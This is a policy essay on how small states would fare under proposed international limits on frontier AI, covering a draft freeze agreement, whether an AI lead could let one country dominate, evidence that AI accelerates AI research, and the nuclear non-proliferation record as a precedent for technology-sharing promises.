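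The United States and China would be the first members of an executive council and could add others later. The council would act only by consensus, so each member would have a veto. A technical body would run the inspections and could make urgent changes for 30 days, but either council member could overrule it.

| Matter | What a small party could do | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the agreement | Recommend changes, and attend a review conference every three years | The United States and China, for all parties |
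| Inspecting a suspicious site | Request an inspection | The United States and China |
| Training a medium-sized model | Submit its code and data | American and Chinese inspectors at the site, either of whom could refuse |
| Buying AI chips from another party | Buy them, with a presumption of approval | The technical body |
| Buying chip-making equipment | Apply | The United States and China |

A small state could ask for an inspection of an American laboratory, but the United States could refuse it. The technical body must pass everything it learns to the United States and China, but it has no such duty to other parties. Scher and colleagues keep the council small so that it can act quickly. They expect the council to add states with significant power or specific leverage over AI. The Netherlands or South Korea could qualify, but Rwanda would not.

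The rules apply even to relatively small projects. Training a model with 30 billion parameters (weights) on another 100 billion tokens takes roughly 2 × 10²² operations. A team adapting an open-weight model to its region's languages, as Singapore does with Sea-Lion, could therefore need written permission from both an American and a Chinese official.

Each party would also have to declare every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and allow the group to be monitored. Mozilla's recommended set-up for Kimi K3 uses 64 chips. A ministry could keep its emergency copy of the model, but inspectors would monitor the machines it runs on, possibly with a device that lets the council disable them.

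Taiwan's position would be even stranger. Scher and colleagues suggest that it declare itself bound without signing, as it already does with the nuclear treaty. The council could limit how many AI chips the world produces each year, and if Taiwan were treated as a party, it would need the council's consent to buy new chip-making machines. That would give Beijing a veto over the growth of Taiwan's most important industry, which is hard to imagine Taipei accepting.

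### What a small state would gain

The most valuable benefit would come from the freeze itself, and Rwanda would not have to bargain for it. People could go on using existing models, including open-weight ones. The United States and China would keep any stronger models they had already trained, but the open-weight models Rwanda could fall back on would largely stop falling further behind the best closed ones.

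The agreement would also have some direct benefits for small states. Council members would pay its regular budget. MIRI expects small countries to hesitate because monitoring is expensive relative to their economies and they have few intelligence staff, so it proposes that richer parties share the cost. It also proposes giving members access to the coalition's compute for socially beneficial uses, and giving poorer countries technical help. The draft agreement doesn't guarantee a minimum amount of either, so this is a weaker version of the access-for-restraint bargain.

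Countries that did not sign would lose access to new AI chips and could face bans on their AI services and, if necessary, sanctions. A poor state might therefore sign mainly because the penalties for refusing would be too severe, which in Krasner's terms would be closer to coercion than to a contract.

### How the freeze would end

The November draft agreement has no expiry date. A party may leave with 12 months' notice, but it must first give up or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment, and the other parties may still use force against it if it then pursues superintelligence. Leaving could require Taiwan to dismantle much of its chip industry.

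*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, published in July 2026, recommends an easier exit. The first agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. The conditions would have to cover loss of control, catastrophic misuse and harm to society. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A party could withdraw earlier in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. The paper bases that period on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, which took about as long.

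A small state would get regular chances to renegotiate and could leave without handing over its machines. But because the date is fixed, developers who expected the limits to end could spend the last year preparing to race.

The paper ranks preserving sovereignty second among its criteria, after ensuring that the conditions reflect the real danger, because states that feel too constrained are more likely to break the agreement. This reasoning protects powerful states better than weak ones, since few would worry about Rwanda breaking it. The paper also suggests that a chosen group of signatories could approve the move to the next phase if unanimity proved too difficult. A small state should try to join that group, or at least get a vote on its membership. The paper assumes that NATO members and China sign first, which would give Estonia a part in the original negotiations, while Singapore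 and Rwanda would probably face pressure to sign a finished text.

### Enforcement by force and lost benefits

Scher and colleagues would let parties sabotage, seize or bomb AI facilities as a last resort, whether or not the target had signed the agreement. A state that acts must have credible evidence and publicly explain its purpose. It may not annex territory or change the target's government, and it must stop once the danger has passed. Scher and colleagues argue that governments would use force anyway if they understood the threat, and that clear rules make both violations and abuses less likely.

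The council would review each attack afterwards, but it needs consensus, so the United States or China could block a finding against itself. A hub like Singapore would be most exposed, because a foreign tenant might break the rules in one of its data centres without the government's knowledge. The draft gives an accused government 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain. A country with a handful of AI specialists would struggle to meet those deadlines, and the draft lets others act sooner in an emergency.

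The other serious drawback is lost progress. Scher and colleagues accept that a freeze might last decades and would mean giving up some useful AI. They would exempt specialised work such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and self-driving cars, and they think even a 10% chance of human extinction justifies the remaining losses. Someone who thinks extinction is far less likely could reasonably reject that trade-off. Rwanda may lose less than it first appears, because it has yet to use most of what existing AI can do. But patients anywhere would lose a great deal if only better AI would help to cure their diseases.

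### The calls to slow down

In September 2026, the heads of several leading companies called for slower AI development. Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed shared safety standards and outside monitors, and OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk soon agreed, according to The Week's *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown*. This makes restraint somewhat more feasible, since companies that want to slow down have less reason to lobby against limits. But as *Against Coercion* (2026) notes, industry leaders did not ask for a complete freeze and still think people can control advanced AI.

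The two governments responded badly. President Trump called the warnings "a hoax" and said that whoever wins with AI wins. Amodei had also asked for tighter curbs on Chinese developers to preserve the American lead. The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call* reports that China Daily, a state newspaper, dismissed the proposal as an attempt to protect American dominance. *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026) reported that experts expected no agreement from the presidents' summit that month. An expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought that slowing the race could be harder than negotiating the Cold War's nuclear treaties.

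On the same day as the China Daily editorial, however, a Chinese standards body raised one of Amodei's concerns. It warned that AI was showing a tendency towards "recursive self-improvement", meaning that it helps to build better AI. The warning suggests that Beijing takes part of the danger seriously. But self-improvement would also make the November draft harder to apply. Scher and colleagues designed it mainly to monitor training, assuming that existing models could do little to advance superintelligence. If those models can now do more, inspectors would also have to check what people use them for, which is much more difficult.

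*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to argue that a moratorium can serve a state's own interests if losing control would be costly enough. The choice depends heavily on a government's beliefs, as an example with invented values shows. Suppose a superpower values a joint pause at 50 and winning the race at 100, and that racing alone would give it a 90% chance of winning and a 10% chance of losing control. It would prefer the pause only if it counted losing control as a loss of more than 400. If the chance of losing control were 30%, a loss of 67 would be enough. Evidence that AI is hard to control could therefore change policy more than anything a small state could offer or threaten.

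Small states can still help to gather and publicise that evidence. In September, world leaders at the UN called for restraint in the race. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed the call on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce the dangers of AI, but said the situation required practical solutions. A slowdown among American companies alone would give open-weight models more time to catch up. But if the slowdown came with tighter curbs on Chinese developers, small states could lose the source of their best open-weight models.

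## Whether a lead in AI lets one state overpower the rest

The five views rest on different guesses about how fast frontier AI will improve and how hard it will be to copy. In October 2026, Winter-Levy and colleagues at Carnegie turned those guesses into two variables: the speed of progress and the frontier premium (the best systems' lead over cheap or open ones). Each can be high or low, which gives four scenarios. They call fast progress with a large premium "Chokepoint World". Their other three names fit the remaining combinations most naturally like this:

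| Scenario | Progress | Premium | View that fits it best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | Bargaining with something the leader needs, or joint ownership if bargaining fails |
| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | Using AI well, and quickly |
| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | Bargaining, or accepting non-proliferation in return for access |
| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | Using AI well, at a pace institutions can manage |

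The case for banning superintelligence is strongest when progress is fast, but a small premium would make a ban harder to enforce because more developers could break it.

In Chokepoint World, performance depends on enormous amounts of compute, developers find ways to stop distillation, and American export controls hold. The United States widens its lead over China and has the motive and the means to keep its best systems to itself. Winter-Levy and colleagues note that the two variables are linked, since heavy spending on compute could produce both fast progress and a large premium. They also note that the world may move from one scenario to another.

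They find that a chokepoint is useful in almost every scenario and most useful in the dangerous ones, which favors Taiwan. Rwanda does far better when the premium is small, because the models it can download are then nearly as good as the best. Singapore could do well in either small-premium scenario, since it adopts technology faster than most countries.

At the end of 2026, AI progress is fast and the advantage of having the leading model looks modest, with the best open-weight model about three months behind the best public one. The question is whether that could change enough for one country to pull far ahead of all the others.

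### The argument for domination

The argument that AI could give one country a decisive strategic advantage, enough to overpower all the others together, has four steps:

1. AI does more and more of the work of improving AI, so progress speeds up.
2. The leading country has the best AI for this work, so its lead grows.
3. Its AI systems invent, design and manage across the whole economy, and its output grows much faster than everyone else's.
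4. It uses the new technology and wealth to build forces that no one can resist.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which MacAskill co-wrote, gives the reasoning behind the large numbers. The world's total research effort grows by less than 5% a year, because it takes decades to raise and train more scientists. The total thinking AI systems can do is growing more than 500 times as fast as the human total. Once AI contributes about as much as humans do, total research effort would start to grow at roughly AI's rate. The paper predicts that this will produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years.

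When the paper appeared, AI developers were using about 4.5 times more compute each year in their largest training runs. Better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third each year, and improvements made after the main training were worth roughly another threefold gain. Together, these had the same effect as increasing training compute more than thirtyfold every year.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) sets out two conditions for a lead in AI to let one state overpower the rest militarily. Superintelligence would have to bring a sudden leap in military power, because rivals could match a gradual improvement with projects of their own. It would also have to undermine nuclear deterrence. The paper adds that rivals who saw the leap coming could try to stop it by sabotage or attack, so the leader would need to move too fast for anyone to catch up or intervene.

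A small state could lose its independence well before any country gained a decisive strategic advantage. The United States has long been able to overpower Estonia but has not wanted to, partly because it needs allies and has rivals who would exploit the quarrel. A lead in AI that only freed the United States from those concerns would fall far short of a decisive strategic advantage, but it would remove much of what protects Estonia.

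### Evidence that AI speeds up AI research

There is now good evidence for the first step. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures their "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. It was around an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's newer, harder tasks.

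A computer can check the answers to those tasks. Models did worse when METR gave them tasks that require judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing what to research next is more like these judgment tasks than like fixing a program, so AI may speed up a laboratory's work without being able to direct it.

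OpenAI's own figures are also more modest. Its *Research acceleration* estimates that in October the company's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing the code that runs finished models for users. OpenAI says people remain central to the work.

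By this measure, the task length at which agents succeed half the time is under four hours, compared with up to 27 hours on METR's tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses this kind of gap to argue that benchmarks and the forecasts built on them greatly overstate what AI can do in real work, and that the gap is growing. He is right that a laboratory's daily work is messier than a test, but the success rate on the longer tasks still nearly tripled in seven months.

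The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic, which let METR examine its internal data for 11 weeks. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. On Anthropic's own index of benchmarks, the rate of improvement since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that about 80% of the acceleration came from using AI, though METR considers that share very uncertain. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

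Anthropic's staff thought AI made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave this estimate little weight, because it came from informal polls and because speeding up one person's work does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make recent progress look faster by comparison. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that publishing that evidence could show others how to go faster, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. He agreed that AI was speeding up research but said it was hard to tell by how much.

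A third kind of evidence is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text once its main training is done. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, reports that loss on the company's own code fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and is now below 0.8. METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

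That sevenfold figure is weaker evidence for this argument than it sounds. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to automation, although AI has made meaningful contributions to the design of its newest models. The comparison period was also slow. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 came almost three years after GPT-4 but scored little better on this measure, because most of OpenAI's progress in those years came from later stages of training. Pachocki thinks AI could bring a flood of discoveries about pretraining as soon as 2027, which would make automation responsible for a much larger share of the progress.

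None of these measurements shows that the leader's lead is growing, because that depends on whether followers speed up as well. Suppose a follower is four months behind at the old pace of progress. If the leader then moves 1.9 times as fast and the follower stays at the old pace, the lead grows by 0.9 years of old-pace progress every year. If both move 1.9 times as fast, the follower needs only about two months to reach the leader's present level. So far followers have had access to coding agents nearly as good as the leaders', which makes the second case more likely.

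However, that could change if companies keep their best models for themselves. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, reports that Anthropic had not released the models behind its recent acceleration. Comparisons of public models would not show a lead based on unreleased ones.

### What unequal growth would do

The economic step depends on growth rates. Suppose the leading economy produces 26% of world output, about the American share today, and grows at 30% a year while the rest of the world grows at 3%. If *g* is the leader's growth rate, *r* the rest's, and *t* the number of years, the leader's share is

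26(1 + *g*)ᵗ ÷ [26(1 + *g*)ᵗ + 74(1 + *r*)ᵗ]

After ten years, the leader's output has grown from 26 to 358 and the rest's from 74 to 99, so the leader has 78% of the total. After 20 years it has 97%. Other rates give very different results:

| Leader's growth | Growth elsewhere | Leader's share after 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3% | 78% | 97% |
| 30% | 20% | 44% | 64% |
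| 30% | 25% | 34% | 43% |
| 10% | 3% | 40% | 57% |
| 5% | 3% | 30% | 34% |

The gap between the leader's growth rate and that of other states matters much more than the leader's rate alone. If every state grows explosively and the others grow nearly as fast as the leader, the world will be less lopsided after ten years than if the leader grows at 10% a year and the others at 3%.

A temporary difference in growth rates can also have permanent effects. If the rest of the world took five years to copy whatever made 30% growth possible, and then grew at 30% too, the leader's share would rise to 53% and stay there. If copying took two years, the share would settle at 36%. A delay of a few years in getting access could therefore matter a great deal to other countries.

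If the American economy grew by 30% a year and the rest of the world's by 3%, the United States would take about 24 years to reach the 99% of world output that Davidson mentions. To reach it in ten years, the American economy would have to grow by about 81% a year.

The countries left behind could still grow richer. In the example with 30% and 3% growth, the rest of the world is 81% richer after 20 years. Rwanda's citizens might live better than ever while their government had almost no economic weight. Singapore would be in more trouble, because its influence depends on being one of the world's main business centers.

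Nothing like this has begun. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centres had so far raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% counting the stock market boom that came with it. The larger figure is a fiftieth of one year's growth at 30%, and it comes mainly from spending on AI rather than from what AI produces. Furman calls the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large". By his estimate, two years of very rapid progress in AI have added little to output in the leading country, the US. This doesn't rule out much faster growth later, since the argument for such growth concerns AI that can replace most human work.

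### Why the gains might spread

#### Imitation

A lead grows only if the leader advances faster than others can copy it. Followers can train their models on the output of the leader's models, hire its staff, steal its files, or pursue an idea once they know it works. Britain could not keep its textile machinery secret, even though secrets had far fewer ways to get out then.

AI could also make copying harder. An automated laboratory has fewer employees who might leave with its methods, and a company that uses its best model only internally gives rivals no answers to train on. But that company earns nothing from selling the model. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* notes that a lead creates economic value only as AI spreads through the economy, and ideally through allies' economies too, which is hard to combine with strict secrecy. A government that mainly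 wanted a military advantage could restrict AI much more tightly.

#### Physical bottlenecks

Research speeds up only as much as its slowest parts allow. If AI made nine-tenths of a project instantaneous but could not speed up the rest, the project would go ten times faster, and no further improvement in AI could make it faster still. If half of the project had to go at its old speed, AI could at most double the pace.

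*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* accepts that progress would be uneven and expects the largest gains in fields like mathematics and computer science, where researchers can work by reasoning or simulation, and smaller ones in fields like drug development, which need slow or expensive experiments. Factories and power stations also take time to build. An economy growing at 30% a year doubles in under three years, so it would have to double most of its physical equipment about that quickly, or produce much more with what it had.

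Bottlenecks may not protect followers, however, because although they slow the leader, every country faces them and the leader can pay more for scarce equipment. METR saw no evidence of major obstacles to AI progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this conclusion. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, is more cautious about the longer run and says that superintelligence "is not a given", since it may require new breakthroughs.

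#### Complementary inputs

Davidson's hope for other countries rests on complementary inputs, such as the factories and know-how that AI needs to create value. These inputs help other countries less if AI developers keep more of that value. Suppose AI adds $100 of value, and the part developers don't keep is divided among the owners of other inputs in proportion to present world output, 26% of which is in the United States. If American developers keep $20, about $59 goes to people outside the country, compared with about $30 if they keep $60. Several developers selling similar models would probably have to keep their prices down, while a single company far ahead of the rest could charge much more.

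Taiwan's chip plants are the clearest example of a complementary input, because demand for their chips rises with demand for AI. Singapore has skilled workers, a busy port and a reputation for reliable courts, all of which are hard to move. Rwanda has farmland and a young workforce, but AI would have much less to improve there at first. Davidson recommends building factories, robots, batteries and solar power, which few small states can do on a large scale.

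This argument weakens the longer explosive growth lasts. If AI can design robots that build factories, the leading country can make its own complementary inputs, and foreign know-how becomes less scarce once a model has learned it. The argument also assumes that foreign firms can use the best AI. A German machine-tool maker without it would compete against American firms that had it.

### Nuclear deterrence

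A country with most of the world's output would still face other countries' nuclear weapons. Nuclear deterrence works because a state that is losing a war can still destroy some of the attacker's cities. To overcome deterrence, the attacker would have to destroy almost all of its enemy's weapons before launch, or intercept those that were launched. AI might help the attacker find submarines and mobile launchers, break into command systems, or guide interceptors.

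The political scientist James Fearon argues that AI will provide neither a reliable first strike nor a perfect defence against a well-prepared nuclear power (in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, RAND, 2025). He reasons that an attacker cannot rehearse such a complex operation under real conditions, while the defender can use decoys, move its weapons at random, keep computers off any network, and find other ways to deliver a bomb.

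A first strike has to be extremely reliable to destroy an entire arsenal. Suppose the defender has 200 warheads in separate places, and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. On average, two would survive, and the chance of destroying them all is only 13%. To raise that chance to 90%, the attacker would need about a 99.95% chance of destroying each warhead.

This calculation assumes that what happens to each warhead does not depend on what happens to the others. A cyberattack that disabled the whole command system is more worrying because it might stop every launch at once. But the attacker would have only one chance to find out whether it worked, and the defender could keep some weapons under commanders who do not depend on that system.

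If Fearon is right, a country with a huge economic and conventional military lead still could not safely invade a nuclear-armed peer, and the strictest form of decisive strategic advantage is very unlikely. But another contributor, Karl Mueller, warns that fear of a disarming strike could provoke an attack even if such a strike is technically impossible. Katzke and Futerman think a threatened nuclear power might choose a limited attack on data centres and chip plants, hoping to avoid a full-scale war. Taiwan's plants would be an obvious target, and a data centre in Singapore could become one.

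Few small states can rely on nuclear weapons of their own. Israel is the only state with fewer than 15 million people that is widely believed to have them. Davidson suggests that middle powers maintain forces able to retaliate after a first strike, which Britain and France could do. Others depend on a protector, which for Estonia and Japan is mainly the United States. This protection has always been less certain than a state's own deterrent. In 1961 Charles de Gaulle asked President Kennedy whether the United States would trade New York for Paris.

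AI could make American nuclear protection more or less believable. If it improved American missile defences, the United States would risk less by defending Estonia, and Russia would have more reason to believe that it would. If AI improved Russian or Chinese forces enough to threaten American weapons, the risk to the United States would grow. Either way, American nuclear weapons do not protect Estonia from the United States itself. An ally that backed the winner would depend on the winner's goodwill, as in the Vassal's Wager.

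Taiwan has no treaty promising it nuclear protection, and neither Singapore nor Rwanda has a nuclear protector. Rwanda might gain some indirect safety from a stalemate among the nuclear powers, since they would still compete for votes and friends. But a nuclear deterrent would not stop a supplier from raising prices or ending a ministry's access to a model, because no government would start a nuclear war over either. Fearon worries more that AI will help small groups make biological or chemical weapons and turn societies against themselves, and poor states have the least capacity to deal with either.

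### Observations that would favour each side

Experts are divided about how widely the ability to build frontier AI will spread. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, published in July 2026, reports a survey of more than 350 people who work on foreign policy, security, law and related fields. Of these, 46% expected only two or three actors to be able to build frontier AI in 2035, while 54% expected dozens. Only 10% gave answers near the middle of the scale. More than 60% thought that a government takeover of a leading laboratory would concentrate the technology, and more than 65% thought that a major open-source release would spread it.

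Better evidence should appear well before 2035.

| What to watch | Would favour domination | Would favour a spread of power |
|---|---|---|
| How far followers trail, counting unreleased models | The lag grows beyond a year while progress speeds up | The lag stays at a few months |
| Judgment in AI research | Models choose research directions that experts find valuable | Models remain much better at tasks with checkable answers |
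| Growth | American output grows several points faster than other rich countries' for years | Countries that import AI gain about as much |
| AI prices | One developer charges far more than its costs and keeps its customers | Developers keep undercutting each other |
| Factories and power | Automated plants reproduce much faster than people could build them | Construction, energy and testing keep their usual pace |
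| Nuclear forces | A country learns to track submarines or disable launch systems reliably | Hiding weapons stays easier than finding them |

Military evidence would be the hardest to obtain, because a government that learned to track submarines would have strong reason to keep it secret. Unreleased models are also difficult to compare unless companies let outsiders inspect them, as Anthropic did. Prices and growth figures are public, but growth figures in particular would reveal the change late. If the leader grew 30% a year and the rest of the world 3%, the leader would pass half of world output in about four and a half years, and official figures take months to appear. By the time the trend was certain, the leader might already need much less from Taiwan than it does today.

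## Whether promises to share a technology are kept: the nuclear record

A state that cannot stop the leader in AI from pulling ahead has to hope that the leader will share. After the Second World War, the countries with nuclear technology promised to share its peaceful uses, and most other states eventually agreed, partly in return, not to build nuclear weapons. That record covers eighty years and several suppliers, so it is better evidence of whether such promises are kept than the four years since the United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips in October 2022.

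### From world ownership to a uranium bank

In June 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Its representative at the United Nations, Bernard Baruch, offered to give up that monopoly in a speech reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946). Under his plan, an international authority would own or manage every atomic activity that could threaten world security, and license and inspect the rest. It would spread its plants and stockpiles around the world. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones, but only once controls and punishments were working. No great power could veto a punishment for violations.

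Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, with governments banning the bomb first and discussing enforcement afterwards. He also refused to give up the veto. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* describes six months in which neither side changed its position, while the Soviet Union worked on its own bomb. The plan had failed by early 1947. Each government wanted the other to give up its protection first, and any plan for joint ownership of frontier AI would have to solve the same problem.

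In December 1953, after the Soviet Union had tested its own weapons, President Eisenhower proposed a smaller plan. Governments would give uranium to an international agency, which would distribute it for medicine, farming and electricity (*Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" Speech*, 1953). He said one advantage was that governments could begin without first agreeing on worldwide inspection.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957, but nobody needed its uranium. David Fischer, a former senior official there, writes in *Looking back*, an article for the agency's thirtieth anniversary, that uranium was plentiful, competitive nuclear power was still years away, and suppliers dealt directly with their customers. The agency turned instead to technical assistance for developing countries and to radioisotopes, which are useful in medicine and farming. Its founders had not planned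 either task. A country like Rwanda can use such help without having a nuclear power station.

### What the Non-Proliferation Treaty promised

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 turned these offers into a bargain. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1967, which covers the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. The main terms, in the text published by UNODA, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, are these:

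- Under Article I, nuclear-weapon states may not give anyone nuclear weapons or help other states to make them.
- Under Article II, all other parties promise not to make or acquire them.
- Under Article III, those other parties accept IAEA inspection (safeguards) of all their peaceful nuclear activities, and suppliers may sell nuclear material to them only under safeguards.
- Article IV recognises every party's right to peaceful nuclear energy. Parties that are able to must help others develop it, with particular regard for poorer regions.
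- Under Article VI, all parties promise to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament.

The treaty defines the duties of the weaker states much more precisely than those of the stronger ones. A founding party without nuclear weapons had 180 days to start negotiating its inspection agreement and another 18 months to bring it into force. Articles IV and VI set no deadline, quantity or price, and give no way to decide whether a supplier has done enough.

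Small states influenced the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Ireland, with fewer than three million people, began campaigning for one at the UN in 1958 and won a unanimous resolution in 1961. The United States and the Soviet Union then wrote the main drafts, but eight non-aligned countries took part in the Geneva negotiations. Mexico pressed for an article on disarmament, and for a duty to share nuclear technology as well as a right to use it. Sweden helped to obtain regular reviews of the treaty. The non-aligned countries did not get a disarmament timetable or a binding promise that nobody would attack them with nuclear weapons. There was still no such binding promise when Ukraine signed the Budapest Memorandum in 1994.

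States without nuclear weapons also got a treaty with a limited initial term, and after 25 years the parties had to decide whether to extend it. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely, and the states without nuclear weapons gave up their best chance to demand more. The review conference of May 2026 was the third in a row to end without agreement among the 191 parties, according to AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026). Six months later, Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, found continuing disputes over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses.

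The treaty has still been worth having for most small states. Only ten countries have ever built nuclear weapons, far fewer than many governments feared in the 1960s. Even a state without a reactor benefits when its neighbours don't have nuclear weapons.

### Tarapur and the law of 1978

India never signed the NPT, but it had an earlier and more specific promise from the United States, which agreed in 1963 to supply uranium for 30 years to a power station at Tarapur, north of Bombay. American companies built two reactors there, which opened in 1969. The contract barred India from buying the fuel anywhere else, according to Singh's *Fact file of US nuclear policy in South Asia*.

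In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device. The plutonium came from a research reactor, not from Tarapur. Canada had supplied the reactor for peaceful purposes, and the United States had supplied its heavy water. Congress responded with a law requiring most foreign customers to accept inspection of all their nuclear sites. The 1963 agreement had required inspection only of Tarapur and its fuel, and India refused to open its other sites.

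The fuel supply became uncertain even before the law passed. In January 1978 President Carter promised the Indian parliament that the fuel would come. Two months later, the parliament heard that a shipment had been held up while Congress considered the bill (Parliament of India, 1978). In 1980 Carter approved another shipment, and the Senate allowed it by two votes.

The United States then applied the law to the existing agreement and stopped supplying fuel from 1983, ten years early, according to Business India (1993). An American embargo on spare parts also led India to cut each reactor's output from 210 to 160 megawatts. France took over the fuel supply, but in 1993 it too decided to stop. Down To Earth's *France stops supply of uranium* (1993) reports that some Indian officials saw the decision as a ploy to make India sign the NPT. China and later Russia then sold India fuel. Nuclear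 Engineering International reported that the United States accused Russia of breaking its non-proliferation commitments.

The American government had a serious reason to act, because India had used peaceful help to build a bomb. The Wisconsin Project's *Stopping the Indian Bomb* argued in the 1980s that suppliers should use their controls much more vigorously. But Congress changed the terms of the deal after India had built a power station that depended on it. A small state that signs a long contract for AI faces the same risk even if it behaves perfectly, because another country's misuse might lead to a new law. Tarapur also shows that an exclusive contract can be dangerous, since India could replace its supplier only after both governments agreed to a change.

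### Iran's share of Eurodif

Iran tried to secure its supply of enriched uranium through ownership. In the 1970s the shah's government lent $1 billion towards a French enrichment plant run by Eurodif, a European consortium. In return, Iran received an indirect stake of 10% and a right to a tenth of the plant's output. After the revolution of 1979, the new government cancelled much of Iran's nuclear programme and stopped paying. When it later asked for uranium, France refused to deliver any.

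In a 1991 settlement between the two governments, France repaid about $1.6 billion and Iran kept its indirect stake but got no uranium. Iranian officials have often cited this as a reason to enrich uranium at home. Iran had abandoned its own side of the deal first, so this is not a clear case of a broken promise, but it does show that owning shares in a supplier doesn't guarantee supply. Singapore's and Qatar's stakes in Anthropic gave them no better protection in June 2026.

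### Rules made by the suppliers

The Tarapur dispute was partly about one contract, but suppliers also changed the rules for everyone. Countries that only bought nuclear technology had no vote on these changes. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India* (2011) says that the United States created the Nuclear Suppliers Group in direct response to India's test. Seven exporting countries began meeting in London in 1975 and published common guidelines in 1978. In 1992 the group, which had grown, made inspection of all of a buyer's nuclear sites a condition of new sales.

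Sometimes a buyer could not learn a supplier's decision from public statements. France dropped its sale of a plutonium reprocessing plant to Pakistan in 1978 but refused to publicise the decision because it feared a backlash at home, according to the Wilson Center's *From the Peaceful Atom to the Peaceful Explosion*.

The suppliers could cite the treaty to defend their rules. The New Paradigms Forum's *NPT Article IV* argues that a state can claim the benefits of peaceful technology only if it meets its non-proliferation duties, and that Article I forbids nuclear-weapon states to help anyone build a bomb. This is a fair reading, but Article IV doesn't specify who decides whether a state has met those duties. In practice, each exporter decides for itself whether a customer is trustworthy enough.

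The Nuclear Suppliers Group made an exception for India in 2008. Under American pressure, it agreed to allow nuclear trade with India, which still had not signed the NPT or opened all its nuclear sites to inspection. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand held out longest. Any of them could have blocked the decision, because the group works by consensus, but they gave way. India had a huge market and was becoming an American partner. A small country that had broken the same rules would have had little hope of a similar exception.

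### Where the bargain worked

The United Arab Emirates is the best example of a promise that was kept. In 2009 it signed an agreement with the United States to give up enrichment and reprocessing, the two technologies most useful for making a bomb. A South Korean company then built four reactors, which now supply about a quarter of the country's electricity.

The Emirates made this safer by buying uranium and enrichment services from companies in several countries, and by securing the right to ask for new terms if the United States gives another Middle Eastern state a better deal. It was also a valuable customer, with a contract worth about $20 billion. Rwanda could copy that clause in an AI agreement, but it would have far less purchasing power.

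### The fuel bank in Kazakhstan

In 2019 the IAEA finally opened a bank of the kind Eisenhower had described, though much smaller and with a narrower purpose. It holds 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium at a plant in eastern Kazakhstan. The IAEA says this could make enough fuel to power a large city for three years. The money came from donations of $150 million, enough to run the bank for 20 years, according to the newspaper Al Bayan. The investor Warren Buffett gave a third, Kuwait and the Emirates gave $10 million each, and Norway gave $5 million.

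A country has to meet several conditions before it can buy:

- It is a member of the IAEA, and exceptional circumstances have disrupted its fuel supply.
- It cannot get the fuel on the market or from another government.
- It accepts inspection of all its nuclear material.
- The IAEA's board is not considering any problem with its safeguards.

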